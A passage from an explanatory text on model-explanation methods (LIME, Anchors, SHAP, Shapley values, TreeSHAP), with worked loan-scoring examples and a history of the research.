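| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 43/9 ≈ 4.78 |
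| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 22/9 ≈ 2.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 13/9 ≈ 1.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −8/9 ≈ −0.89 |

We can check the coefficient for the missed payment by comparing weighted averages. With a missed payment, the model's average output is (1 × 5 + ½ × 2) / 1½ = 4. Without one, it is (½ × 1 + ¼ × 0) / ¾ = 2/3. The difference is 10/3. (This shortcut works because the weights treat the two features independently.)

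The surrogate predicts 4.78 for an applicant whose real score is 5. Its two attributions add up to 17/3, or about 5.67, so they don't satisfy completeness either. Two-thirds of the total weight is on samples with high debt, so the missed payment gets two-thirds of the two shared points. Debt also gets two-thirds of them, for the same reason. (Kernel SHAP changes the weights so that the scores add up correctly.)

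If we limit the explanation to one feature, K-Lasso keeps the missed payment. The surrogate becomes 2/3 + (10/3)·z₁, which predicts a score of 4 when z₁ = 1.

### Did the explanations help people?

Ribeiro's team first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the team knew which words mattered. Each classifier used at most ten words to judge any one product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

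They also trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online newsgroups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of messages it had not seen in training. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Since the test messages came from the same newsgroups, the test couldn't reveal the problem.

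They then removed many of these words by hand, made a second version of the classifier, and tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects.

| Classifier | Newsgroup test messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the original classifier, which did worse on the web pages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw explanations of how each classifier labeled six messages and guessed which would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Most chose correctly, both with LIME and with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. They did better with LIME, but much of the benefit may have come from seeing any reasonable list of words.

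An extension called SP-LIME picks a small set of examples whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. People chose more accurately when they saw messages picked this way than when they saw random ones. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning crossed out words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

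In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro's team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As they intended, it labeled animals in snow as wolves. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
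|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The flaw was also easy for LIME to show, since snow fills whole patches of an image. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can reveal a crude flaw, but weaker evidence about how often LIME is right when nobody knows what the flaw is.

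### How near is "near"?

The choice of kernel width σ can change the scores. In the loan example, a very wide kernel gives all four samples almost equal weight, and the attributions approach (3, 2), the same as integrated gradients. A very narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to the applicant's own case, and the attributions approach (4, 3), the same as removing each feature in turn. We got (10/3, 7/3), which lies between these, because we chose to halve the weight for each missing feature.

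Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME does with tables of numbers. For a table, LIME divides each feature into ranges, by default quarters of the data, and a feature counts as "on" if a sample falls in the same range as the original input. If the model is linear, their formula for a feature's coefficient amounts to this:

slope × (weighted average of the feature inside the range − weighted average outside it).

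So the coefficient is proportional to the slope, and a feature that the model ignores correctly gets zero. But if the two averages are equal, an important feature gets zero too. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are the same size. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the input itself is generally wrong, however many samples LIME draws.

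The disappearance depends on measuring distance between the samples' actual values. LIME's standard software compares their on/off lists instead, so the width can't change the averages inside and outside a range and doesn't affect LIME's coefficients for a linear model. The width still matters when features interact, as they do in the loan model.

In a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed the standard LIME software. They confirmed that it handles linear models well, but found that it can give misleading explanations of models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that if the model is smooth, LIME's score for an image patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. This similarity was found after both methods had been published, and it doesn't show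 that either was derived from the other.

### Different answers to the same question

Because LIME draws its samples at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest of 500 trees, drawing 1,000 samples and listing the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. The lasso adds to this variation because small changes in the samples can change which features it selects.

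Drawing more samples reduces the random error in LIME's explanations. For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg's bound on this error halves when LIME draws four times as many samples. But nobody knows in advance how many samples are enough. Using existing training examples instead of random samples gives the same explanation every time, though according to *OptiLIME* (2020), this may imitate the model badly in regions with few training examples.

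More samples may not solve a related problem, which is that two nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near an input x for the x* that maximizes

‖e(x) − e(x*)‖ / ‖x − x*‖,

where e(x) is the list of attribution scores for x. A large value means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the explanation. When they added a little noise to pictures of handwritten digits, the classifier's probabilities barely moved, but LIME's explanations sometimes changed dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive of the methods they tried on digits. They blame its use of whole patches, though some of the variation may have come from the random sampling.

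Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the main objection to this test themselves. If the model responds to background noise, an accurate explanation should change with the noise. They think that is acceptable for someone debugging the model, but not for someone trying to learn about whatever the model predicts. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that explanations from a continuous version of LIME can't change faster than the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ here is the spread of the random samples. The guarantee gets weaker as the samples move closer to the input, and it does not cover the ordinary version that switches patches on and off.

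### Samples unlike real data

LIME deletes random words from a sentence, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may produce unpredictable outputs for such fragments, and LIME fits its surrogate to those outputs.

This also makes it possible to fool LIME. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues, including LIME's co-author Sameer Singh, built classifiers that could tell LIME's artificial samples from real cases. The classifiers discriminated by race on real cases but used a harmless feature on the artificial ones, so LIME's explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature. A lender could use the same trick to get a discriminatory model past an auditor who relies on LIME.

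### Anchors

In *Anchors* (2018), LIME's creators, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, complain that a reader can't tell which other cases a LIME explanation applies to. In their example of a film-review classifier, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect it to be positive in "not very good" as well.

Their alternative is an if-then rule called an anchor. A rule A is an anchor for the prediction f(x) if it holds for x and if, among altered inputs z that also satisfy it,

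P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ,

where they set τ to 0.95. This probability is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a risk score of 2 or more. In our loan table, everyone with a missed payment scores 2 or 5, so "missed payment" is an anchor for rejection. "High debt" isn't, because an applicant with high debt and no missed payment scores 1 and gets the loan.

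The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It draws extra samples only when it must distinguish between candidates with similar precision. Among the rules that are precise enough, it returns the one with the widest coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what models would do on new cases, and to answer only if they were very confident. One model predicted income, another predicted rearrest, and a third answered questions about two photographs. The table shows the results after the students had seen one explanation.

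| Task | Right, no explanation | Right, LIME | Right, anchor | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Photograph 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Photograph 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

The "right" columns count only the cases that people answered. With anchors, people were seldom wrong and took less time, but they answered only about half as often as with LIME. On income, they predicted roughly 43% of all cases correctly with anchors, compared with 61% correctly and 28% incorrectly with LIME. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong guess about the model does serious harm, but less clearly so if it doesn't.

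Anchors also need many conditions when a prediction is close to the model's dividing line. For a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions and would apply to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME may be preferable in such cases. An anchor doesn't assign amounts to features, so it isn't an attribution in the sense used here.

### Surrogates for language models

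One recent way to avoid broken sentences is to have a language model fill in the missing words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words of a text fixed and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the others. Half the new texts should keep the classifier's original label, and half should change it. An earlier method, LLiMe (2025), had a language model paraphrase the whole text, which changes so many things at once that it is hard to tell which one mattered.

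Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 texts and compared each method's scores with the words human annotators had marked as important. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random marked word above a random unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on film reviews and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences, while integrated gradients scored 0.665 and 0.540. They report that LIME-LLM improved on ordinary LIME by 34% and 135%, which implies that ordinary LIME scored about 0.51 and 0.25.

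Even the best of these results is not far above guessing. Agreement with people is also a poor test of whether an explanation is true to the model, because it would count an explanation as mistaken for correctly showing that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". LIME-LLM also tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so its choice of samples may partly determine which words it finds important.

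Unlike the classifiers in that test, which output a probability for each label, a chatbot outputs text, so LIME needs a number to predict and suitable parts of the input to remove. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that removing fragments of words damages the text too much, and it adapts LIME to whole sentences for a fair comparison with its own method. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) makes small edits to the prompt and measures how much each edit changes the prompt's meaning.

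*RoPE-LIME* (2026) deals with commercial models that are expensive to run thousands of times and may not reveal their probabilities. It keeps the large model's answer fixed and gives it to a small open model, along with versions of the prompt that have sentences or paragraphs masked. It measures how much the masking changes the small model's probabilities for the words of that answer, then fits a linear surrogate to predict these changes, using LIME's exponential kernel. This saves many calls to the large model, but the scores describe how the small model responds to the prompt. They explain the large model's answer only if the two models respond in the same way.

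## How did a rule for dividing payoffs become SHAP?

LIME's scores for the loan applicant add up to about 5.67, although there are only 5 points to explain. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, can fit a surrogate of the same form but weights the samples differently, so that the scores add up to exactly 5. The weights come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for what each player could expect to gain from a game in which players can team up. Statisticians later found the same rule without realizing it was his, and by 2010 two computer scientists were using it to explain single predictions.

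### Shapley's rule

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that any group of players S could earn together. Such a group is called a coalition, and the empty coalition earns nothing. If all the players cooperate, they earn v(N) and need a rule for dividing it.

We can treat the loan model as a game whose players are its features. Features in the coalition take the applicant's values, and the rest stay at their baselines. The payoff is 2 for the missed payment alone, 1 for the debt alone, and 5 for both together.

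Now suppose the players join one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, and it can depend on who is already there. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For the loan applicant there are only two orders.

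| Order | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment joins first | 2 | 3 |
| High debt joins first | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley values are therefore 3 and 2, which means that each feature gets one of the two shared points.

Textbooks usually justify the rule with four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The players' shares add up to v(N). This is completeness under an older name.
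- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy.** A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

Shapley himself listed three, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency also covered players who add nothing.

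The loan model shows why the axioms allow only one division. We can split it into three games with payoffs 2·x₁, x₂ and 2·x₁·x₂. Debt is a dummy in the first game, so the missed payment gets both points. The missed payment is a dummy in the second, so debt gets the one point. The two features play identical roles in the third, so they get one point each. By additivity, the missed payment gets 3 points in total and debt gets 2. Shapley noticed that any game can be split into games like these, each of which has a fixed payoff, possibly negative, when every member of a certain group is present and zero otherwise.

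This argument relies heavily on additivity, the axiom that is least clearly about fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced it and the dummy axiom with a condition called strong monotonicity. If the game changes so that a player adds at least as much as before to every coalition, that player's share must not fall. For example, if a lender revises its model so that a missed payment adds more points in every combination with other features, the missed payment shouldn't get a lower score. The nucleolus, a rival rule for sharing payoffs, fails even a weaker test, since a player's share can shrink when the total grows and nothing else changes.

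Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. His proof starts with a game in which no coalition earns anything, so efficiency and symmetry give every player zero. Strong monotonicity implies that a player's share depends only on that player's marginal contributions. So in any other game, a player who adds nothing to any coalition must also get zero, and the proof builds up from there to more complicated games. Lundberg and Lee cite the version published in 1985 for SHAP's uniqueness theorem.

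### Statisticians divide R²

Statisticians had a similar problem with R², the proportion of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for. People often want to know how much of R² to credit to each variable. This is simple to work out when the variables are uncorrelated, but correlated variables can account for some of the same variation.

Suppose a lender predicts its losses from borrowers' income and credit history. Income alone gives an R² of 0.40, credit history alone gives 0.30, and together they give 0.50. If income enters the regression first, it adds 0.40 and credit history adds 0.10. If credit history enters first, it adds 0.30 and income adds 0.20. Averaging each variable's contribution over the two orders gives income 0.30 and credit history 0.20, which add up to 0.50.

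Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* traces this method to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. William Kruskal made the idea better known in 1987, but he mainly recommended averaging a slightly different quantity, each variable's share of the variation that the earlier variables had left unexplained. In the lender's case, credit history entering second accounts for 0.10 of the remaining 0.60, or 0.17, and income entering second accounts for 0.20 of the remaining 0.70, or 0.29. Averaged over both orders, the shares are 0.34 for income and 0.23 for credit history. They add up to 0.58, more than the regression's whole R², so Kruskal's version doesn't satisfy completeness and isn't the Shapley value of R².

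Other researchers kept reinventing the 1980 method. Chevan and Sutherland published it as "hierarchical partitioning" in 1991, and Budescu's "dominance analysis" of 1993 produces the same shares. Stufken pointed out in 1992 that Chevan and Sutherland's shares were Shapley values. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, started from game theory instead. They wanted to deal with correlated variables, which can make the coefficients misleading and even give a useful variable a negative share of R². Pintér says in *Regression games* that Lipovetsky and Conklin didn't know about the earlier papers. Lundberg and Lee cite only Lipovetsky and Conklin from this literature, which makes the link between regression and Shapley values appear to date from 2001, nine years after Stufken pointed it out.

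Pintér takes the repeated rediscovery as a sign that averaging over orders is a natural idea in statistics. He also restates Young's conditions for regression: the shares should add up to the total fit, interchangeable variables should get equal shares, and a variable that improves the fit more should get a larger share.

These demands still allow a result that many people would find odd. Imagine two variables with a correlation of 0.8, only one of which has a nonzero coefficient in the full regression. The other variable accounts for 64% of the explained variation if it enters first, because it is a good stand-in, and for none of it if it enters second. Its average share is 32%, although the regression equation ignores it. Grömping defends this outcome when the question is causal. A variable can have a coefficient of zero because it acts entirely through the others, and it would then be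 wrong to call it unimportant. But it can also have a coefficient of zero because it is just a side effect, and the regression can't distinguish between the two. (The same difficulty returned with SHAP, as a dispute about how to fill in absent features.)

### A payoff for one prediction

Shares of R² describe how well a model fits a whole dataset. To explain one applicant's score, we need a payoff that depends on her feature values and that we can compute without knowing how the model works.

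Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, supplied one. They were dissatisfied with methods that remove one feature at a time, including Kononenko's own from 2008, because these fail when either of two features would be enough on its own, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Their example is "1 OR 1", where hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so neither seems to matter.

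They solved this by considering every subset of features. The payoff Δ(S) of a subset S is the model's average output when we know only the features in S, minus its average output when we know none. To compute these averages, they let the unknown features take every possible value, all equally likely. For "1 OR 1", the average output is 3/4 when both values are hidden and 1 when we know either or both of them. So each value has a payoff of 1/4 alone, and the two together also have a payoff of 1/4. The Shapley values split this equally, giving 1/8 to each.

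The loan applicant's score of 5 is 3 points above the average of 2. Knowing only about the missed payment raises the average to 3.5, and knowing only about the debt raises it to 3. The Shapley values are 1.75 for the missed payment and 1.25 for the debt. These are the averages of the scores we got earlier from two decision trees for this model, (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 1).

Štrumbelj and Kononenko started with interactions rather than averages over orders. They defined the interaction of each group of features as the part of the payoff that no smaller group accounts for, and divided it equally among the group's members. They then proved that this gives the Shapley value and cited Shapley, so they connected their method to game theory themselves.

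With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, so they estimated the values by sampling, building on an algorithm that Castro and colleagues had published for games in 2008. To estimate the contribution of feature i to the output for x:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. Make an input that takes its values from x for feature i and every feature before it in the order, and from y for the rest.
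3. Make a copy in which feature i also takes its value from y.
4. Run the model on both and record the difference.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

Each repetition needs only two runs of the model, however many features there are. The method works for any model we can run. Unlike the version Štrumbelj and Kononenko published the year before, it never retrains the model.

### Influence as intervention

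In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick arrived at a similar calculation from a different starting point in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. They wanted reports that a person could use to learn why a system had rejected her, or that a regulator could use to check whether the system discriminated.

In their example, a moving company screens job applicants by computer. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated, so hiring is correlated with both. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the approval rate for women stays the same, but when the analyst does this with lifting ability, the rate rises. The system therefore uses lifting ability and not gender. This matters legally because the company might be able to defend a test of strength as a business necessity.

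Their basic measure of the influence of input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where Q is the quantity of interest, such as the approval rate for women, X is the original input, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same input with feature i replaced by an independent random draw. Because Q can be almost any statistic, the method can also explain a gap in approval rates between two groups. Sometimes no single input has much influence but a set of them does. For such cases Datta and colleagues measure what an input adds to different sets and average the results with the Shapley value, which they knew as a measure of power in voting.

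They use causal language, describing the replacement of an input as an intervention and the altered data as counterfactual. They argue that measures of association can't reveal which inputs a system uses. As with the sex column on the loan form, the intervention shows what causes the system's decision, not what would have happened if a woman had trained to lift heavier weights.

Of the work that Lundberg and Lee cite in the SHAP paper, Quantitative Input Influence has the clearest connection to causal thinking. But they describe it as a way of approximating Shapley values, and the main text of their paper doesn't mention interventions.

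### One form and three properties

Lundberg and Lee's starting point is that an explanation is itself a model. As in LIME, a list z′ records which features are present (1) and which are absent (0), and the explanation has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

They call any method that produces such an explanation an additive feature attribution method. Of the six existing methods that they put in this class, three were already based on Shapley values: Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and Quantitative Input Influence. Lundberg and Lee then ask for three properties:

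- **Local accuracy.** The explanation's output for the original input equals the model's output, so the scores and φ₀ add up to f(x).
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity condition, with features as the players. Missingness mainly adapts his result to lists that mark each feature as on or off, and all six methods already satisfied it.

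The paper's central theorem is that only the Shapley values have all three properties. It draws on Young's proof, but symmetry isn't on the list, and Lundberg and Lee say that one of his conditions is redundant in their setting. The loan model suggests that symmetry is not redundant, at least with the properties as printed. A rule that always adds the missed payment first and the debt second gives scores of 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and gives nothing to absent features. It is also consistent, because each score is what the feature adds to one particular coalition, and that can't fall if the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. But its scores are not the Shapley values. Adding symmetry to the list would close the gap, but then the user has to accept four conditions instead of three.

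To apply the theorem, we also need to specify what the model outputs when some features are absent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's expected output given the features that are present, E[f(z) | z_S]. In practice, they usually assume that the features are independent and fill in the absent ones from the data or with a typical value. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in the method.

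### LIME with different weights

LIME's scores don't have all three properties, because its creators chose its weights by judgment. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. A list with k of the M features present should get the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of different lists with k features present. They call this the Shapley kernel, and the method that uses it Kernel SHAP. LIME's penalty for complexity has to go.

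When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero, so these two lists have infinite weight. In other words, the surrogate has to match the model exactly on the baseline and on the original input. For the loan model, this gives φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 5. The other two lists each have the weight 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = ½, so the regression minimizes

½(2 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)².

If we substitute φ₂ = 5 − φ₁, this becomes ½(2 − φ₁)² + ½(φ₁ − 4)², which is smallest when φ₁ is halfway between 2 and 4. So φ₁ = 3 and φ₂ = 2, the same as averaging over the orders. The surrogate is exact for the applicant and the baseline, but it predicts 3 instead of 2 for the missed payment alone and 2 instead of 1 for the debt alone.

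With more features, the Shapley kernel gives the most weight both to lists that keep nearly every feature and to lists that keep almost none, which looks strange to anyone used to LIME. LIME gives the most weight only to the first kind, because they are closest to the original input. With ten features, the Shapley kernel gives a list with one feature present or one feature absent a weight of 0.1, and a list with five present a weight of about 0.0014. A list with one feature present shows what that feature does alone, and a list with one absent shows what the missing feature does when all the others are present.

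The full regression uses all 2^M lists, so when there are many features, Kernel SHAP runs the model on only a sample of the lists. Lundberg and Lee compared it with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of a hundred. They repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model to reach the same accuracy, particularly when they added a penalty to the regression. LIME's scores could differ significantly from the SHAP values.

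Lundberg and Lee also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit. In one story, three men answered five, four and zero questions correctly and together earned $5, based on the highest score. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In the other, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, so each symptom's Shapley value is 1. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is some evidence that people find the rule fair, although asking them to share prize money strongly encourages a fair division. We can't learn much from it about whether SHAP helps anyone understand a neural network.

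### What did reviewers think was new?

All three reviewers of Lundberg and Lee's paper praised its use of Shapley values, according to the reviews the conference published. One called it "very novel", and another called it an excellent insight that Shapley values could explain models. None mentioned Štrumbelj and Kononenko or Quantitative Input Influence, though the paper describes both. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with the idea of using Shapley values for single predictions.

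Lundberg and Lee describe Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method as already known and say that they designed SHAP values to align closely with it. They also thank Štrumbelj, Zick, LIME's Marco Ribeiro and DeepLIFT's Avanti Shrikumar for feedback on the 2017 paper. Their own contributions were to put the six methods in one class, connect LIME's regression with Shapley values, and design faster approximations for particular kinds of model. They acknowledge in a footnote that the regression had a precedent in econometrics.

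The most detailed review of Lundberg and Lee's paper was also the most critical. The reviewer called the proof for Kernel SHAP incomplete and found an error in Max SHAP, a fast method for functions that output their largest input. If a = 10 and b = 6, with baselines of 9 and 0, then b never affects the maximum, but the algorithm gave b a score of 3. The reviewer later wrote that the authors had corrected the problems.

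The same reviewer thought that the examples in the user study favored SHAP, and described a case where SHAP's scores might seem wrong. A neuron that detects a certain pattern outputs zero when given random noise. A person would probably say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give positive scores to the pixels that happen to fit the pattern and negative scores to the others.

According to the reviews of Lundberg and Lee's paper, SHAP also influenced DeepLIFT, whose creators had used early versions of the paper to justify changes to their method. DeepLIFT began without game theory, but its later version drew on it. Lundberg and Lee in turn built Deep SHAP, which passes multipliers back through a network as DeepLIFT does but calculates them from the Shapley values of the network's small components.

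### Why trees are easier

Sampling gives only estimates, and exact values take too long to compute for most models. In 2021 Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. The average is easy to compute for a decision tree, but for logistic regression no known method is fast in every case.

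TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, takes advantage of the easy case. A forest's output is a sum or average of its trees' outputs, so additivity lets us explain each tree separately and combine the scores in the same way. Within a tree, whether an input reaches an endpoint depends only on the features in the questions that lead there.

To see how this helps, we can give the loan model's tree one endpoint for each kind of applicant and ask which coalitions of features would lead our applicant to each endpoint.

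| Endpoint | Score there | Reached when | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt | 5 | both are present | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Missed payment only | 2 | only the missed payment is present | 1 | −1 |
| High debt only | 1 | only the debt is present | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | both are absent | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2 |

The negative numbers arise because adding the second feature takes the applicant away from that endpoint. In a tree with a hundred features but only six questions on each path, every endpoint involves at most six features, so its game is small. TreeSHAP tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would follow each branch, without listing the coalitions themselves.

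For T trees, each with at most L endpoints and at most D questions on a path, the work grows as T × L × D². With 1,000 trees, 64 endpoints and six questions, that is about 2.3 million, which is trivial for a computer. Going through every subset of 100 features would take about 10³⁰ steps.

Models without such a structure still need sampling, which researchers have continued to improve. In 2025, Christopher Musco and Teal Witter published Leverage SHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP that more often samples the lists with the most effect on the regression. They prove a bound on its error when the number of model runs grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of features.

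### Is a fair division a good explanation?

In 2020 Elizabeth Kumar and three colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that satisfying the axioms doesn't make a rule for sharing payoffs a good explanation. A model can't run without a feature the way a game can continue without a player, so people using the method have to invent the payoffs for incomplete coalitions. The paper also argues that people want explanations for particular purposes, such as comparing one outcome with another or deciding what to change, and that Shapley values aren't designed for either.

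This can seriously mislead the loan applicant. Suppose again that the lender rejects anyone with a score of 2 or more. SHAP attributes 3 of her 5 points to the missed payment, so she might reasonably conclude that without it she would score 2 and still be rejected. In fact she would score 1 and get the loan, because a missed payment adds 4 points on top of high debt, which she already has. SHAP averages those 4 points with the 2 points that a missed payment adds alone.

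Averaging also hides the interaction that misled her. A model with no interaction, 3·x₁ + 2·x₂, gives her the same Shapley values. TreeSHAP's creators offered a partial remedy called SHAP interaction values, which would assign 2 points to the missed payment, 1 to the debt and 2 to the combination. She could then work out the right answer, but a model with many features has many pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

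Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly proposed choosing the baseline to fit the question. An applicant who wants to know why she was rejected when others were approved could use the approved applicants as the baseline. This answers much of the complaint about comparisons, though she would still have to run the model again to find out what a particular change would do.

The objection is convincing against using SHAP scores as advice, but less so against using them to divide a total. Anyone who accepts the axioms and the payoffs has to accept the Shapley value, and for some purposes, such as dividing R² among predictors, a fair division was the original goal. Sarpong and Commey treat choosing a method as choosing which properties to keep. They cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

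## Does a SHAP value measure a causal effect?

One version of SHAP measures how changing a model's inputs affects its output. It measures the effect of changing something in the world only under conditions that few datasets meet. Other versions measure different things, some of which aren't causal.

Do-calculus was applied to SHAP mainly after publication, as a correction. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's payoffs as the model's expected output given the features present, then approximated them by assuming that features are independent. Two years later, three researchers at Amazon argued that the definition was wrong and that the approximation was the right quantity. They based their argument on Pearl's do-operator, which marks a value as set from outside.

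### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Let S be the features in a coalition, x_S the applicant's values for them, and X the features of a person drawn at random from the data. The two payoffs are

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the random person's values for all the other features. The conditional payoff averages over only the people who match the applicant on S. The interventional payoff averages over everybody, after overwriting their values for S with the applicant's. (Some papers call them observational and marginal, or on-manifold and off-manifold.) If the features are independent, the payoffs are the same.

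Suppose a lender records high debt in two columns, x₁ and x₂, which always agree. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model reads only the first column, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For an applicant at (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the SHAP values of the two columns must sum to 1/2.

| Known features | Conditional payoff | Interventional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
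| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional payoffs, whichever feature joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. With interventional payoffs, x₁ always adds 1/2 and x₂ always adds nothing, so their values are 1/2 and 0.

### The case for intervention

This example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They object that the conditional version gives half the credit to a column that the model ignores. The axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing still holds, because it is about payoffs, and learning x₂ changes the conditional payoff by revealing x₁. Janzing's team credit Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi with noticing the problem earlier, though without a causal argument.

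Their own argument separates the applicant's true features from the values that somebody feeds into the model. The two normally match, but we can change what we feed in without changing the applicant. The inputs are the only causes of the output. If we set some of them to x_S, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the interventional payoff. This requires no knowledge of how debt, income and employment affect each other in the world. For a single feature, it is also Friedman's partial dependence.

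Janzing and colleagues say that Datta, Sen and Zick's paper on Quantitative Input Influence already contained all these ideas, at least implicitly. The practical purpose of their own 2019 paper was to stop people from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional payoff more accurately.

Janzing's team also ran experiments on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its slope times its difference from its average. Interventional Shapley values came much closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model, that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the result was almost guaranteed.

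### The case for realistic inputs

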